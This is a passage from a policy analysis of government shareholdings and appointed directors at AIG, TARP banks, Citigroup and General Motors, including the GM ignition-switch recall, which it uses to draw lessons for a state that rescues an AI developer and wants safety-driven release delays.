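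The same section contained the only public goal in the agreement. In an early draft, the New York Fed asked the trustees to consider AIG's ability to repay its loans and the need to manage AIG without disrupting financial markets. The trustees saw that these aims might conflict and wrote to Baxter on October 30, 2008 to ask how independent they would be. The New York Fed kept both aims in the final text but described them as its "nonbinding views" and as consistent with maximising the value of the stock. Feldberg testified that this satisfied the trustees. If a rescuer of an AI developer wanted trustees to consider public safety, a clause like this would let them do so only where safety also raised the share price. For trustees to go further, the rescuer would have to make the goal binding and state what happens when it conflicts with the value of the stock.

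Under the standard of conduct in section 3.03(a), trustees were not liable for anything they did in good faith if they had no reason to think it unlawful and reasonably believed that it followed the agreement and was "in or not opposed to the best interests of the Treasury". The words "not opposed to" gave them some latitude. A trustee who supported cautious board candidates would have been hard to sue, provided the trustee honestly believed that the general fund would not suffer.

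The indemnity in section 3.03(d) was broader still. The trust would cover a trustee's losses and legal costs as long as the trustee had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. The indemnity did not repeat the good-faith requirement or mention the Treasury's interests. If the trust's account ran short while the loan agreement was in force, the New York Fed would pay and AIG would reimburse it, with a right to recover the money from the trust later.

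Under section 3.05(b), trustees did not have to offer business opportunities to the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG, and could pursue them for their own profit. A company director would normally have to offer such an opportunity to the company first. The trustees had other business interests and each earned $100,000 a year from the trust, so the New York Fed might have found it hard to recruit them without this clause. But the exemption had practical importance because AIG was selling off businesses at the time.

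Under section 3.02, the New York Fed could remove a trustee who faced charges for a serious crime of dishonesty, or whom it reasonably judged untrustworthy or derelict in their duties. It could not remove a trustee merely because it disagreed with how they voted. The other two trustees could also remove a colleague if they agreed in good faith that this was best for the trust. The Board of Governors could end the arrangement by withdrawing its authorisation.

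The trustees had less freedom to sell the shares than to vote them. Section 2.05 required them to plan a sale that would maximise value, but they needed the New York Fed's prior approval for any disposal, and the New York Fed had to consult the Treasury Department first. The New York Fed also controlled the defence of lawsuits against the trustees. If the trustees found the agreement ambiguous, they could wait for the New York Fed's written instructions, which they then had to follow. The agreement gave outsiders no rights, so AIG's other shareholders could not have used it to challenge a vote.

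### Two layers of duty

The directors the trustees elected had the same duties as any other AIG director, which the previous section described. Although the trustees could choose directors for the Treasury's benefit, those directors had to act in AIG's interests. If the trustees had wanted AIG to sell a subsidiary cheaply to repay the government sooner, the board would have had to refuse unless the sale was also good for AIG.

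The trust would have added no caution to the release decision. A value-maximising trustee would favour release, because waiting would cost the general fund about $0.55 billion (77.9% of shareholders' $0.7 billion net loss), while the trust's accounts would not include the $7.5 billion benefit to outsiders.

The trustees' best chance to promote safety would have been through their influence on how the board worked. Under Section 3.05(i), they were to work with AIG and its board to secure "corporate governance procedures satisfactory to the Trustees", and AIG's loan agreement required the company to use its best efforts to provide a board satisfactory to the trust. Trustees with the same powers over an AI developer could press for the safety committee and regular test reports that an individual director can also demand.

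### What the trustees did

The government had already taken control of AIG when the trustees took up their role. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had picked Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate, as chief executive before AIG's board discussed the choice. A New York Fed team of hundreds of officials and advisers was monitoring the business. One of the New York Fed's outside lawyers had written in September 2008, "We plan to take out the board and insert our own people." By October, Sarah Dahlgren, who led the monitoring team, was recommending new directors to the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner.

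The trustees hired the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart to help find board candidates and proposed them at the annual meeting in June 2009. They went on to nominate and elect 11 of AIG's 13 directors. Wheeler found that they consulted the New York Fed before voting. The trustees did not attend board meetings and got much of their information about AIG from the New York Fed, whose representatives did attend.

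It is hard to say how independent the trustees were. Luigi Zingales, an economist who testified for AIG's former shareholders, thought the trust left the government in control, because it existed for the Treasury's benefit and the New York Fed appointed the trustees. But a sensible shareholder would also ask a well-informed lender for its opinion, and Wheeler described no case in which the New York Fed ordered the trustees to choose a particular director. The trustees had few staff of their own, however. A trust meant to disagree with a government about the safety of an AI model would need people who could assess the model without relying on the government's account.

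### The trustees before Congress

In April 2009 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2009) invited the trustees to explain their role and what they had done. Members wanted to know whether the taxpayers' investment was adequately protected, and many were angry that AIG had paid large bonuses after its rescue.

Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009), in *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust*, replied on May 13 that this was "the critical question". Their job was to vote in the Treasury's best interests and with a view to maximising the value of the stock. They declined to judge whether the government should have rescued AIG. They had concentrated on the board, reviewing its committees and its members' skills, and were looking for new directors. They refused to become "a shadow board", arguing that talented directors and managers would not work under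 one, which would make it harder to repay the public.

The trustees said they shared the public's concern about bonuses but would leave the details to AIG. They had asked Liddy and the board to develop a company-wide pay policy by the end of the year that rewarded long-term value and discouraged undue risk-taking. Considine (2009), in *Statement of Jill M. Considine*, defended the use of the New York Fed's information by saying that the trustees always applied their independent judgment to it and hired their own advisers when necessary.

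The pay request is a fair example of what such trustees can do. They pressed for a policy that many members of Congress wanted, asked for quarterly reports on it, and justified it to AIG as good business. But throughout their statement, they treated the public interest as a matter of getting taxpayers' money back. They mentioned that one goal of AIG's restructuring plan was to reduce the danger the company posed to the economy, but did not say what they would do if pursuing that goal lowered the value of the stock.

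Verret criticised the trust agreement in congressional testimony, which the Mercatus Center summarises in *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*. He examined how the agreement defined the trustees' duty, its clause on business opportunities, and its provisions on indemnity and immunity. He warned against using it as a model for the trusts that officials were then considering for Citigroup and other rescued companies.

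The trust agreement supports much of this criticism, especially of the indemnity. Whether the loose standard of conduct was a flaw depends on the trust's purpose. Verret wanted trustees to serve investors, and "not opposed to the best interests of the Treasury" is too weak a standard for that. A government that wants trustees to have room to consider safety might prefer the loose wording.

### The directors the Treasury chose itself

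The Treasury soon gained seats on AIG's board that did not depend on the trustees. In April 2009 it exchanged its $40 billion of preferred shares for a new series and agreed to provide up to $30 billion more in return for a second new series. Both carried a 10% dividend that did not accumulate, so AIG never had to make up a payment it missed. But once AIG had missed four quarterly dividends, the Treasury had the right to elect directors. On April 1, 2010 it appointed Donald Layton, a former JPMorgan Chase executive, and Ronald Rittenmeyer, a former head of the technology company Electronic Data Systems.

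The trustees had chosen some of AIG's directors, and the Treasury had now chosen others. The trust was meant to keep the government at a distance from AIG, but it covered only one of the government's holdings. A rescuer that sets up a trust but also holds ordinary preferred stock can therefore end up appointing directors directly whenever the company runs short of cash.

In January 2011 AIG repaid the New York Fed, and the government exchanged its preferred shares, including the trust's, for 92.1% of the common stock. The Treasury sold the last of those shares in December 2012.

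### Whether the rescuer owed shareholders anything

Maurice Greenberg ran AIG until 2005. His company, Starr International, was one of AIG's largest shareholders, and in November 2011 it filed two lawsuits on the same day. One accused the New York Fed of breaching its fiduciary duty under Delaware law. The other accused the United States of taking shareholders' property in violation of the Constitution.

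The suit against the New York Fed concerned an effort to stabilize the financial system that may have cost AIG's shareholders a great deal. In late 2008 the New York Fed and AIG funded a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy securities with a face value of $62 billion from banks that AIG had insured against losses on them. The banks ended up with full face value. Starr alleged that many would have accepted less and that the New York Fed had used AIG to give them a "backdoor" bailout. If so, AIG's shareholders paid for stability that mostly benefited others, much as a developer's shareholders would if it delayed a model for safety. AIG also had a business reason to agree, because the deal ended demands for collateral that were draining its cash. The directors who approved the deal had joined the board before the crisis, so the New York Fed got its way as a lender and did not need appointees.

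SDNY Blog's *Starr Lawsuit Against NY Fed Over AIG Bailout Dismissed* reports that Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the suit in 2012 because Starr had not shown that the New York Fed had enough control over AIG to owe it a fiduciary duty, and because Delaware law could not apply to the New York Fed's rescue of AIG in any case.

The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, upheld the dismissal on the second ground alone. Judge John Walker (2014), in *Starr International Co., Inc. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, reasoned that a fiduciary under Delaware law must act in the best interests of the company's shareholders. The New York Fed had to act in the public interest and could make emergency loans when failing to do so would harm the economy. Because the two duties were in "significant and direct conflict", federal law displaced Delaware's, whether or not the bank had exceeded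 its powers. In June 2014, the Supreme Court declined to hear Starr's appeal (Carrier Management, 2014).

Walker's ruling strongly protects a federal rescuer, but it covers only the New York Fed and the rescue measures that Starr challenged. It did not free AIG's directors from their duties to shareholders. The court also did not need to decide whether the trustees, who controlled most of the votes, owed AIG's other shareholders the limited duties of a controlling shareholder. Feldberg testified that the trustees believed they owed their duty to the Treasury, not to the common shareholders.

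An agency that rescued an AI developer could rely on this precedent most confidently if it acted in an emergency and a federal statute gave it a public duty that conflicted with shareholders' interests. The argument would be weaker if, two years after the rescue, the agency asked a stable company to delay a model. The New York Fed could not make a loan like AIG's to a single developer, because since 2010 the law has limited its emergency lending to programmes open to a broad range of borrowers.

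### A victory without damages

Starr's other case went to trial in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government. Starr wanted more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders. Judge Wheeler ruled in June 2015 that the Federal Reserve Act had not authorised the New York Fed to demand shares in return for a loan, or to take over a borrower and run it. But he awarded no damages because he found that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its common shares would have been worth nothing.

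On appeal, the Federal Circuit threw out Wheeler's ruling on the shares in 2017. Chief Judge Prost (2017), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, held that the alleged harm had been done to AIG, so the claim belonged to AIG alone. She rejected Starr's argument that the government already controlled AIG when it demanded the stock. A lender can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer without becoming a fiduciary of the company that accepts it. The court did not decide whether the New York Fed had been entitled to take shares at all, and it did not endorse Wheeler's disputed findings of fact. In March 2018, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

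Starr also complained about a vote in June 2009, after the trust had its voting rights. The vote reduced the number of AIG shares in circulation and left enough unissued stock for the government to convert its holding. The government accepted that shareholders could sue directly over this, because by then it was the majority controlling shareholder. Starr still lost because the courts accepted that the main purpose of the vote had been to keep AIG listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

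This gives a state another reason to settle any safety conditions before it owns shares, while it can still bargain as an outsider. If it waits and uses its votes to impose them, private shareholders can argue that it is using its control to exploit them.

### AIG's board decides whether to sue

Because the claim over the shares belonged to AIG, its fate depended on a decision by AIG's directors in January 2013. Starr had not asked them to sue at first, reasoning that a company under government control was very unlikely to sue the government. It made its demand on September 21, 2012, once the government had lost voting control, according to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2013). AIG could bring the claims itself, let Starr bring them on its behalf, or refuse the demand.

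The directors had to consider the demand, and the public was furious that they might accept it. AIG was running advertisements at the time thanking America for its rescue. According to MPR News' *Facing backlash, AIG won't join lawsuit against US* (2013), a congressman from Vermont told the company, "Don't even think about it." The law firm Simpson Thacher (2013), which advised the board, reported that on January 9 the directors heard presentations from Starr, the New York Fed and the Treasury, and then voted unanimously to refuse.

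The chairman, Robert "Steve" Miller, had joined the board in 2009, when the trustees controlled the vote. He said in an AIG statement that the directors had fulfilled their "fiduciary and legal obligations to AIG and its shareholders". He added that AIG had kept its promise to repay every dollar and thanked America for its support.

Starr told the court that the government had coerced the board and that the directors had not reviewed the claims independently. In June 2013 Wheeler disagreed. Insurance Journal (2013) reported his finding that the board had "made a rational business decision" despite political pressure and threats from a lawyer representing the government. He dismissed the claims that Starr had brought on AIG's behalf, and Starr did not appeal the dismissal.

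AIG's directors gave up a claim that might have been valuable. Starr's demand put AIG's losses at more than $23 billion, and even a 5% chance of recovering that sum would have been worth $1.15 billion before legal costs, more than the assumed $1 billion cost of delaying the model. The court did not require the directors to pursue the claim, which supports the argument that a board may count its standing with the government and the public as a business interest, so long as it hears both sides and reaches its own decision. But AIG's directors could reasonably believe that the lawsuit would fail, so a board that delayed a model at the government's request would have a harder case to make if its own figures showed a net loss.

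## Treasury-appointed directors at rescued banks: what the data show

Hundreds of banks had accepted a clause similar to the one that let the Treasury put two directors on AIG's board after it missed dividends. Economists could therefore compare banks that received such directors, or risked receiving them, with banks that did not.

### Six missed dividends

The banks agreed to the clause when they joined the Capital Purchase Program, the largest of the American bank rescue schemes. The Treasury invested almost $205 billion in 707 institutions between October 2008 and December 2009, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. It usually bought preferred stock that paid a 5% dividend for five years and 9% after that. About 7% of the banks issued debt instead, and for them a missed interest payment counted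 the same as a missed dividend.

The consequences grew as a bank missed more payments. After one, the bank had to stop paying dividends to its common shareholders. After three, the Treasury monitored it more closely. After five, the Treasury could ask to send an observer to board meetings, and after six, consecutive or not, it could nominate up to two directors. Most banks could end that right only by paying everything they had missed.

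The observers were Treasury employees who could report back but had no vote, and a bank could refuse to admit one. Tor and Stovall, in *SNL Report*, counted 48 banks that had accepted an observer by April 2013 and 12 that had refused. The directors could vote, but they did not work for the government. The Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions Capital Purchase Program (CPP)* stated that they "will not represent Treasury" and owed the bank's shareholders the same duties as any other director. Search firms proposed candidates, the Treasury chose among them, and the bank paid those appointed. The appointed directors could not make the bank resume its dividends to the Treasury, because the whole board made that decision.

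### How banks reacted to the threat

*The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) followed 569 of the banks from May 2009 to October 2019. About a third missed at least one payment, and 162 missed six or more at some point. The Treasury used its right to appoint directors at only 16 of those 162, appointing 26 in all.

To test whether banks tried to avoid the sixth missed payment, the researchers counted how many payments each bank had outstanding at the end of every quarter. They found 176 cases of a bank with five outstanding and only 133 of a bank with six, a drop of 24%. The drop between four and five was less than 4%.

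They also measured how much the count of missed payments changed in the following quarter. It rises by one if the bank misses again, stays the same if the bank pays, and falls if the bank makes up old payments. The count rose by an average of 0.77 to 0.80 for banks that had missed one, two or three payments, 0.64 for those that had missed four, 0.42 for five and 0.77 for six.

A simple model accounts for this pattern. A chief executive values running the bank without government appointees and must work to find the cash for each dividend. If *V*ₙ is the value of the executive's position after *n* missed payments, *β* is the weight the executive gives to the next quarter, and *k* measures how burdensome effort is, the best level of effort is *β*(*V*ₙ − *V*ₙ₊₁)/*k*. The difference *V*ₙ − *V*ₙ₊₁ is what the executive loses by missing one more payment. It grows as the bank approaches the threshold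 and disappears once the bank crosses it, so the executive tries hardest after five missed payments.

The break remained when the researchers controlled for the calendar quarter and for each bank's size, profits, bad loans and capital. They also fitted separate lines and curves to the banks on each side of the threshold. The average quarterly change in missed payments jumped by 0.37 to 0.68 at the threshold of six, and a jump that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

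Missing a payment was not always the bank's choice. GAO pointed out that regulators could forbid a weak bank to pay dividends, to preserve its capital. This helps explain why some banks missed so many payments, but not why banks with five missed payments behaved better than banks with two. If anything, a bank that has missed five should be in worse shape. The rebound at six is less informative, because the banks that reached six were those that had not stopped at five.

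Observers don't explain the pattern well either. They could arrive after a bank's fifth missed payment and might have pressed it to pay. But they could stay until the Treasury nominated a director, which could happen only after the sixth. After that sixth missed payment, banks missed payments as often as before.

*The Carrot and the Stick*, Pezone's summary of a later version of the research, describes a further test. After the Treasury announced in 2013 that it had given up appointing directors, banks that had missed fewer than six payments let their capital ratios fall. A capital ratio measures the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures them. The threat of appointed directors had apparently led these banks to hold more capital so that they could keep paying the Treasury.

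That is the closest this evidence comes to an example of putting safety first, since a bank's capital protects people outside the bank. But executives produced the benefit because they wanted to keep government appointees off their boards, and it did not require any appointee's vote.

### Banks that received directors

Most of the directors were experienced bankers. Mücke and colleagues found only one who had previously worked with the bank's chief executive. Of the 19 whose committee work they could trace, 14 sat on at least one board committee, and 10 of those 14 sat on the audit committee, which checks the accounts.

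To estimate the directors' effect, the researchers matched each bank that received one with up to four others in the programme that never did. The matches were similar in revenue, capital, lending relative to deposits, and whether their shares traded publicly. Only 12 of the 16 banks had a close enough match, so the comparison covers 56 banks in total. It runs from four years before the appointment to four years after.

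| | Banks that received directors, before | Matched banks, before | Estimated effect of appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans as a share of all loans | 7.5% | 5.3% | −3.4 points |
| Return on assets | −0.6% | 0.2% | +1.1 points |
| Return on equity | −13.4% | 0.2% | +14.0 points |
| Capital relative to risk | 12.8% | 13.9% | +0.3 points (could be zero) |

Chief executives' pay fell by about 25% relative to the matched banks, and by about 31% after adjusting for the improvement in profits. The executives were no more likely to lose their jobs. Earnings management, the practice of moving profits between years to flatter the accounts, also declined. A bank can do this by setting aside too much or too little for bad loans. Among the roughly 20 banks with traded shares, those with appointees outperformed the others by 64 to 67 percentage points over the following year, though the sample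 is tiny.

Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues caution that the Treasury may not have chosen banks at random. Size was the only consistent predictor of an appointment. The Treasury had also said it would consider where new directors could make a contribution, which favours banks with obvious room to improve. In 2021 the economists wrote that appointments "led to" better performance. In *The carrot and the stick*, published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2024, they wrote only that appointments "were associated with" it. Pezone says the team cannot make a definitive causal claim.

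The banks that received directors may have been recovering from an unusually bad period. They started with worse results than their matches, and the estimated gain in return on equity, 14.0 points, nearly equals the initial gap of 13.5. The researchers found no sign that the gap had been widening before the appointments, which makes a sudden slump an unlikely explanation, but a slow recovery could still account for part of the gain. When they repeated the comparison using only banks that had missed six payments, the improvement in profits remained, but the fall in bad loans became smaller and less certain.

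Planned sales of the banks, or of the Treasury's stakes in them, may explain some of the rise in share prices. Tor and Stovall noted that shares in Citizens Republic and PremierWest had outperformed those of other banks since the two agreed to sell themselves to larger ones. Two more banks' shares outperformed after the Treasury said it would auction its stakes in them. A new director may have encouraged a bank to sell itself, but a struggling bank had good reason to look for a buyer anyway.

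Banks that repaid the Treasury no longer had to keep its appointees, but most boards that had the choice evidently thought they were worth keeping. Of the 26 directors, 16 were still on the board at least a year after their bank left the programme, and only three left before that. The other seven sat at banks that left through a merger or bankruptcy. This makes it less likely that results improved only because executives were embarrassed by the appointees and worked harder to get rid of them.

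### Whom the directors served

The researchers also looked for signs that the directors were serving the government at shareholders' expense. The Treasury and the deposit insurer would gain from a more cautious bank even if it earned less, so a director working for them might have pushed for more capital and safer lending. Instead, profits rose and capital ratios showed no clear change.

The capital estimate is imprecise and consistent with an increase of a point and a half. Fewer bad loans also made the banks safer. But safety and profit improved together, so the directors never visibly had to choose between them. Lower executive pay suited an angry public as well as shareholders.

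At most, this evidence supports the view that a government can find competent, independent directors and that a company may be better run with them. It doesn't show how an appointee would vote in the release decision, where waiting costs shareholders $0.7 billion.

### Citigroup and the dismissal of Vikram Pandit

At Citigroup, directors the government had helped choose removed a chief executive regulators wanted gone. The Treasury had put $45 billion into the bank in late 2008, and in February 2009 Citigroup asked the Treasury to convert part of its preferred stock into common stock. Citigroup also agreed to have a majority of independent directors and appointed six new ones, three of whom had worked in government or bank supervision.

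The Treasury did not formally select these directors, so they are borderline cases of government-appointed directors. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, took a direct part in choosing them, with advice from the Federal Reserve. GAO's *Financial Assistance* found that 73 of the 92 directors then serving at the companies that received the most help had joined since November 2008, and that the boards themselves had nominated many of them.

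Michael O'Neill, one of Citigroup's new directors, was a former bank chief executive who had been a contender for Pandit's job in 2007. He became chairman in 2012. On October 15 of that year he told Pandit that the board had lost confidence in him, and Pandit resigned the next day. Sheila Bair, a former FDIC chair, later wrote that the agency had been unable to oust Pandit immediately, but that the new directors came to agree with the agency after working with him.

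It took the government more than three years to get what it wanted, and it did so by helping to pick people who reached the same view on their own. O'Neill also had a business argument. According to a *New York Times* account that Mücke and colleagues quote, he could tell colleagues that Citigroup's poor relations with regulators were holding the bank back, because the Federal Reserve had refused to let it start paying a dividend.

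Mücke and colleagues suggest that Pandit's fall frightened executives at other banks in the programme. They counted the banks that left by buying back the Treasury's shares in the two years before and after his fall. The number rose from 2 to 15 among banks that had missed enough payments to face a Treasury-appointed director, and fell from 85 to 55 among the rest.

This is weaker evidence than the break at the sixth missed payment. More than two thirds of the statistical effect comes from the slowdown among banks that faced no appointment, many of which had already left the programme. The dividend was also about to rise from 5% to 9%. Of 72 institutions that answered a GAO questionnaire, 37 said the increase had affected their efforts to leave or to retire the Treasury's securities. The economy was recovering too, which made it easier for weak banks to raise money.

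### A trigger for an AI developer

A government that rescued an AI developer could copy the clause and gain the right to appoint directors if the company neglected safety. It would first have to define neglect in a way it could check.

A missed dividend is easy to check because the contract fixes the amount and the date, and the Treasury knows whether the money has arrived. It can also be a sign that the company is in trouble. SIGTARP, the inspector general for the rescue funds, said this was probably true of any bank that couldn't pay even the 2% charged by a sister programme for small lenders. Under that programme, the Treasury could appoint directors after eight missed payments.

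A safety failure is harder to establish than a missed dividend, because the company holds most of the evidence, experts may disagree about how serious a test result is, and the harm may appear long after a release or never. A developer can also stay below six reported incidents by not reporting them, whereas a bank can stay below six missed dividends only by paying, which is what the government wants.

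A workable trigger would therefore have to count actions that an outsider can observe, such as releasing a model before an independent evaluator has finished a required test, refusing an inspector access, or missing a deadline for handing over results. A developer could still meet every such requirement and release a dangerous model, just as a bank can pay its dividends while making reckless loans. The trigger would also have to work faster, because missing six quarterly payments takes a year and a half, and the delay in the release decision lasts three months.

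The banks' behaviour suggests that the threat of government-appointed directors could influence a developer's executives before any are appointed. But if those directors would run the company better, shareholders gain nothing from keeping them out, and executives who gave up $0.7 billion to do so would be protecting themselves. A financial penalty would give the board a proper reason to wait. Suppose the government held $20 billion of preferred stock, and the dividend rose from 5% to 9% for a year if the company released the model before the evaluator had finished. Releasing early would then cost the company an extra $0.8 billion in dividends. That exceeds the $0.7 billion given up by waiting, so common shareholders would be $0.1 billion better off if the company waited.

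## A majority owner that promised not to interfere: General Motors after 2009

The US government could choose directors at General Motors (GM) without waiting for missed dividends. From July 2009 it owned most of the carmaker's shares and had picked most of its board, and it promised to leave the business to the board. Throughout the four and a half years that the Treasury held shares, GM failed to recall cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags.

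### Ten nominees on a board of thirteen

The old General Motors filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. The Treasury had formed a new company to buy the parts worth keeping. According to a General Motors filing, the price included about $19.8 billion of Treasury loans that the old company no longer had to repay. The Treasury received 60.8% of the new company's common stock. *New GM board at center of Opel talks*, in International Business Times, reported that Canada and Ontario held 11.7%, a health-care trust for retired members of the United Auto Workers union held 17.5%, and the old company's creditors held 10%.

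Under the plan in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2009), the union trust could select one director but could not vote its shares. That left the Treasury with about 74% of the votes. The Treasury could also appoint every initial director except the trust's and one for Canada. In July, General Motors (2009), the Treasury, the trust and a Canadian holding company signed a stockholders' agreement that covered the size and composition of that first board.

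The Treasury nominated ten of the 13 directors, according to Reliable Plant's *General Motors names five to board of directors*. Canada and the union trust each chose one, and GM's chief executive, Fritz Henderson, took the remaining seat. Henderson and five of the Treasury's nominees had sat on the old company's board. President Obama had announced in March that most of the directors would be new, and seven of the 13 were.

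Officials and GM's chairman discussed which of the old directors should stay, while the old board led the search for new ones in consultation with the government. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the General Motors Restructuring* (2009), an official said the administration wanted business leaders and others with relevant experience, whatever their politics. Edward Whitacre, a former head of the phone company AT&T, became chairman. The other new directors had run investment firms, a railway, a telecoms manufacturer and a business school, or had analysed car companies for Wall Street. Their biographies, as published by GM, list no experience in vehicle safety.

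### The government's rules for itself

The Treasury published four principles for its shareholdings on May 31, the day before the bankruptcy filing. It would sell its shares as soon as practicable. It could set conditions at the start of a rescue, including changes to the board. After that it would manage its stake in a "hands-off, commercial manner", stay out of daily operations and put no government employees on the board. It would vote only on core governance issues, such as major transactions and the election of directors.

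"We are shareholders, like a lot of other people who don't control companies," an official told reporters that evening. The government's 60.8% of the shares was enough to elect the entire board, so the official was describing how it meant to behave, not what it had the power to do. Another reporter asked whether the government would involve itself in fuel-efficient cars and was told that regulation, including safety regulation, would continue on a track "entirely separate" from the government's role as a shareholder.

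Under these principles, the government could have dealt with safety only at the start. The conditions it planned were meant to protect taxpayers, promote financial stability and encourage growth. It did obtain promises on other subjects, including that GM would pursue a commitment to build a small car in an idle unionised factory, which would raise the US-made share of its American sales from about 66% to over 70%. If the government had enough leverage to influence where GM built a car, it could also have asked for a safety committee on the board. Because it formed the new company itself, it could have put the committee in the charter before there were any private shareholders to object.

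An owner that followed the same principles at an AI developer could elect cautious directors, but it could not ask them to delay a particular model. The law professor Emma Coleman Jordan proposed a very different arrangement, in which "public directors" of rescued companies would answer directly to the government. Verret (2010), in *The Bailout Through a Public Choice Lens*, criticised that idea and preferred independent trustees. Jordan's directors would have had a clearer public mandate than GM's directors, but would still have depended on the company's staff to tell them about problems with its products.

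### What the board did, and what others did to GM

The government's most drastic intervention at GM came before it owned any shares. In March 2009 the Obama administration asked Rick Wagoner, the chairman and chief executive, to step down. GM needed more federal loans to survive, so the government had leverage as a lender and did not need a shareholder vote or a director on the board.

The new board soon overruled GM's managers. Henderson's team had negotiated the sale of Opel, GM's European business, to a group led by the Canadian parts maker Magna, with financial backing from the German government. In August the directors declined to endorse the deal and asked for more information about it and a rival bid. GM was also considering raising $4 billion and keeping Opel. The board accepted the Magna sale in September, then cancelled it in November and kept the business, which angered the German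 government.

In May a White House official had said that Henderson served at the pleasure of the board and that the administration expected the relationship to continue. Henderson resigned on December 1 after losing the directors' support, and Whitacre took over as chief executive. These decisions suggest that the Treasury's nominees used their own judgment. But both were commercial decisions about how to make GM more valuable, so neither required a director to choose between shareholders and the public.

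GM sold shares to the public in November 2010, which cut the Treasury's stake to about a third. The Treasury had sold its last shares by December 12, 2013, when *How Autoworkers Became More Equal Than Others* (Sherk, 2013) put the taxpayers' loss on the rescue of the whole car industry at $15 billion.

Members of Congress had not promised to stay out of GM's decisions, and some tried to influence them. Verret describes how GM got out of a contract with a Montana palladium mine through the bankruptcy court and found a cheaper supplier abroad, and how the state's congressional delegation then pressed it to reinstate the contract at significant cost. Car dealers whom GM was dropping also used their influence in Congress to get their franchises back. Some members wanted to stop GM importing cars from Chinese plants, but the White House said it would leave that decision to the company.

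None of this pressure needed a government-appointed director. It also favoured people who knew what they stood to lose and had a representative to call. People who will die in a defective car do not know it beforehand, and neither do most of the people whom an unsafe AI model might harm. A government that leaves its shareholding open to political pressure may therefore hear much more about factories than about safety.

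### The ignition switch

In some GM cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, a light knock could turn the ignition key from "run" to "accessory". The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

GM's board hired the lawyer Anton Valukas in 2014 to find out why the company had taken so long to recall the cars. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. Valukas (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that a single engineer had approved a switch that fell far below GM's own specification. Other engineers knew about the stalling but did not think it was dangerous, because they did not realise it disabled the airbags. So they argued about whether a repair was worth the money.

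The table sets his account beside what the government and the board were doing. It also draws on Glasscock (2015), the court opinion in a later shareholder suit, *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*. The regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety.

| | GM's staff and lawyers | The government and GM's board |
|---|---|---|
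| 2004–2005 | Engineers investigate the stalling but do not treat it as a safety problem | |
| 2006 | The engineer who approved the switch improves it but keeps the old part number, which misleads later investigators | |
| 2007 | Staff notice that airbags are failing in Cobalts; people outside GM link this to the switch | NHTSA reviews the airbag data and opens no formal investigation |
| 2010 | Outside lawyers warn that a jury might award punitive damages over an airbag failure | NHTSA reviews the data again and opens no formal investigation; the Treasury is the majority owner until November |
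| 2012 | An outside law firm connects the switch to the airbags | The board abolishes its risk committee |
| 2013 | An expert for a victim's family discovers that GM changed the switch | The Treasury sells its last shares |
| February 2014 | GM begins the recall | The directors learn of the problem |

The toll was much higher than GM first acknowledged. Early in 2014 the known count was 13 deaths (Huddleston, 2014, *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle*). GM then set up a compensation fund under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg. In its final report, the fund attributed 124 deaths and 275 injuries to the switch and put its payments at $594.5 million (CNNMoney, 2015). It had accepted 399 of 4,343 claims (Fortune, 2015). Some of the victims died before the government owned any part of GM.

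### Why the directors did not know

Valukas found that nobody told the board about the switch until February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares. GM had no rule requiring its lawyers or engineers to report serious defects to the directors, and no single board committee was responsible for vehicle safety. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis* summarised interviews in which current and former directors and GM officials said the board rarely discussed safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality.

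GM paid for Valukas's investigation, and he and his firm had worked for the company before. Senator Richard Blumenthal called his report "the best report money can buy". The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that the report ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM itself had reported to NHTSA. These criticisms seriously challenge the report's account of the engineers and managers. Its finding that the directors had not known is stronger, because the shareholders who later sued them obtained GM's board papers first. Proof that the directors had known would have greatly helped the shareholders' case, but they argued instead that the directors were at fault for not knowing.

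In August 2010 the board tried to organise its oversight of risk by creating a Finance and Risk Committee, whose charter required it to review how information about risk moved up through the company. By the following April four of the committee's five members were original Treasury nominees. GM's first chief risk officer, Grant Fitz, reported that the company had lacked a "consistent and structured approach" to important risks. A year later the board gave Fitz's job to the general auditor, who kept his existing duties, and in August 2012 it closed the committee and passed its work to the audit committee.

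In March 2012 the committee received a presentation on the company's main risks. One of the events it listed was a quality problem that killed or injured customers. The entry under action required from management or the board was "none". The directors also read customers' complaint letters, reviewed GM's warranty costs and compared its customer satisfaction with that of other carmakers, but the information they received about the cars' quality did not include the evidence that mattered.

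Some of that evidence never got past the legal department. GM's lawyers could settle a case for up to $5 million without asking the general counsel, Michael Millikin. In May 2013 an outside firm advised them that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM's lawyers settled that case for exactly $5 million, and Millikin did not hear about it. Whether a case had to go to him depended on its cost, which is a poor measure of danger. If an AI developer sent only expensive problems to its board, the board could miss a failed safety test in the same way, because a failed test costs almost nothing until someone is hurt.

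Six of the Treasury's ten original nominees were still on the board when the recall began. Being chosen by the government had not given them any information that other directors lacked. The Treasury couldn't have supplied such information either, because it had no long-term staff in Detroit. At AIG, by contrast, New York Fed officials attended board meetings and a large team monitored the business.

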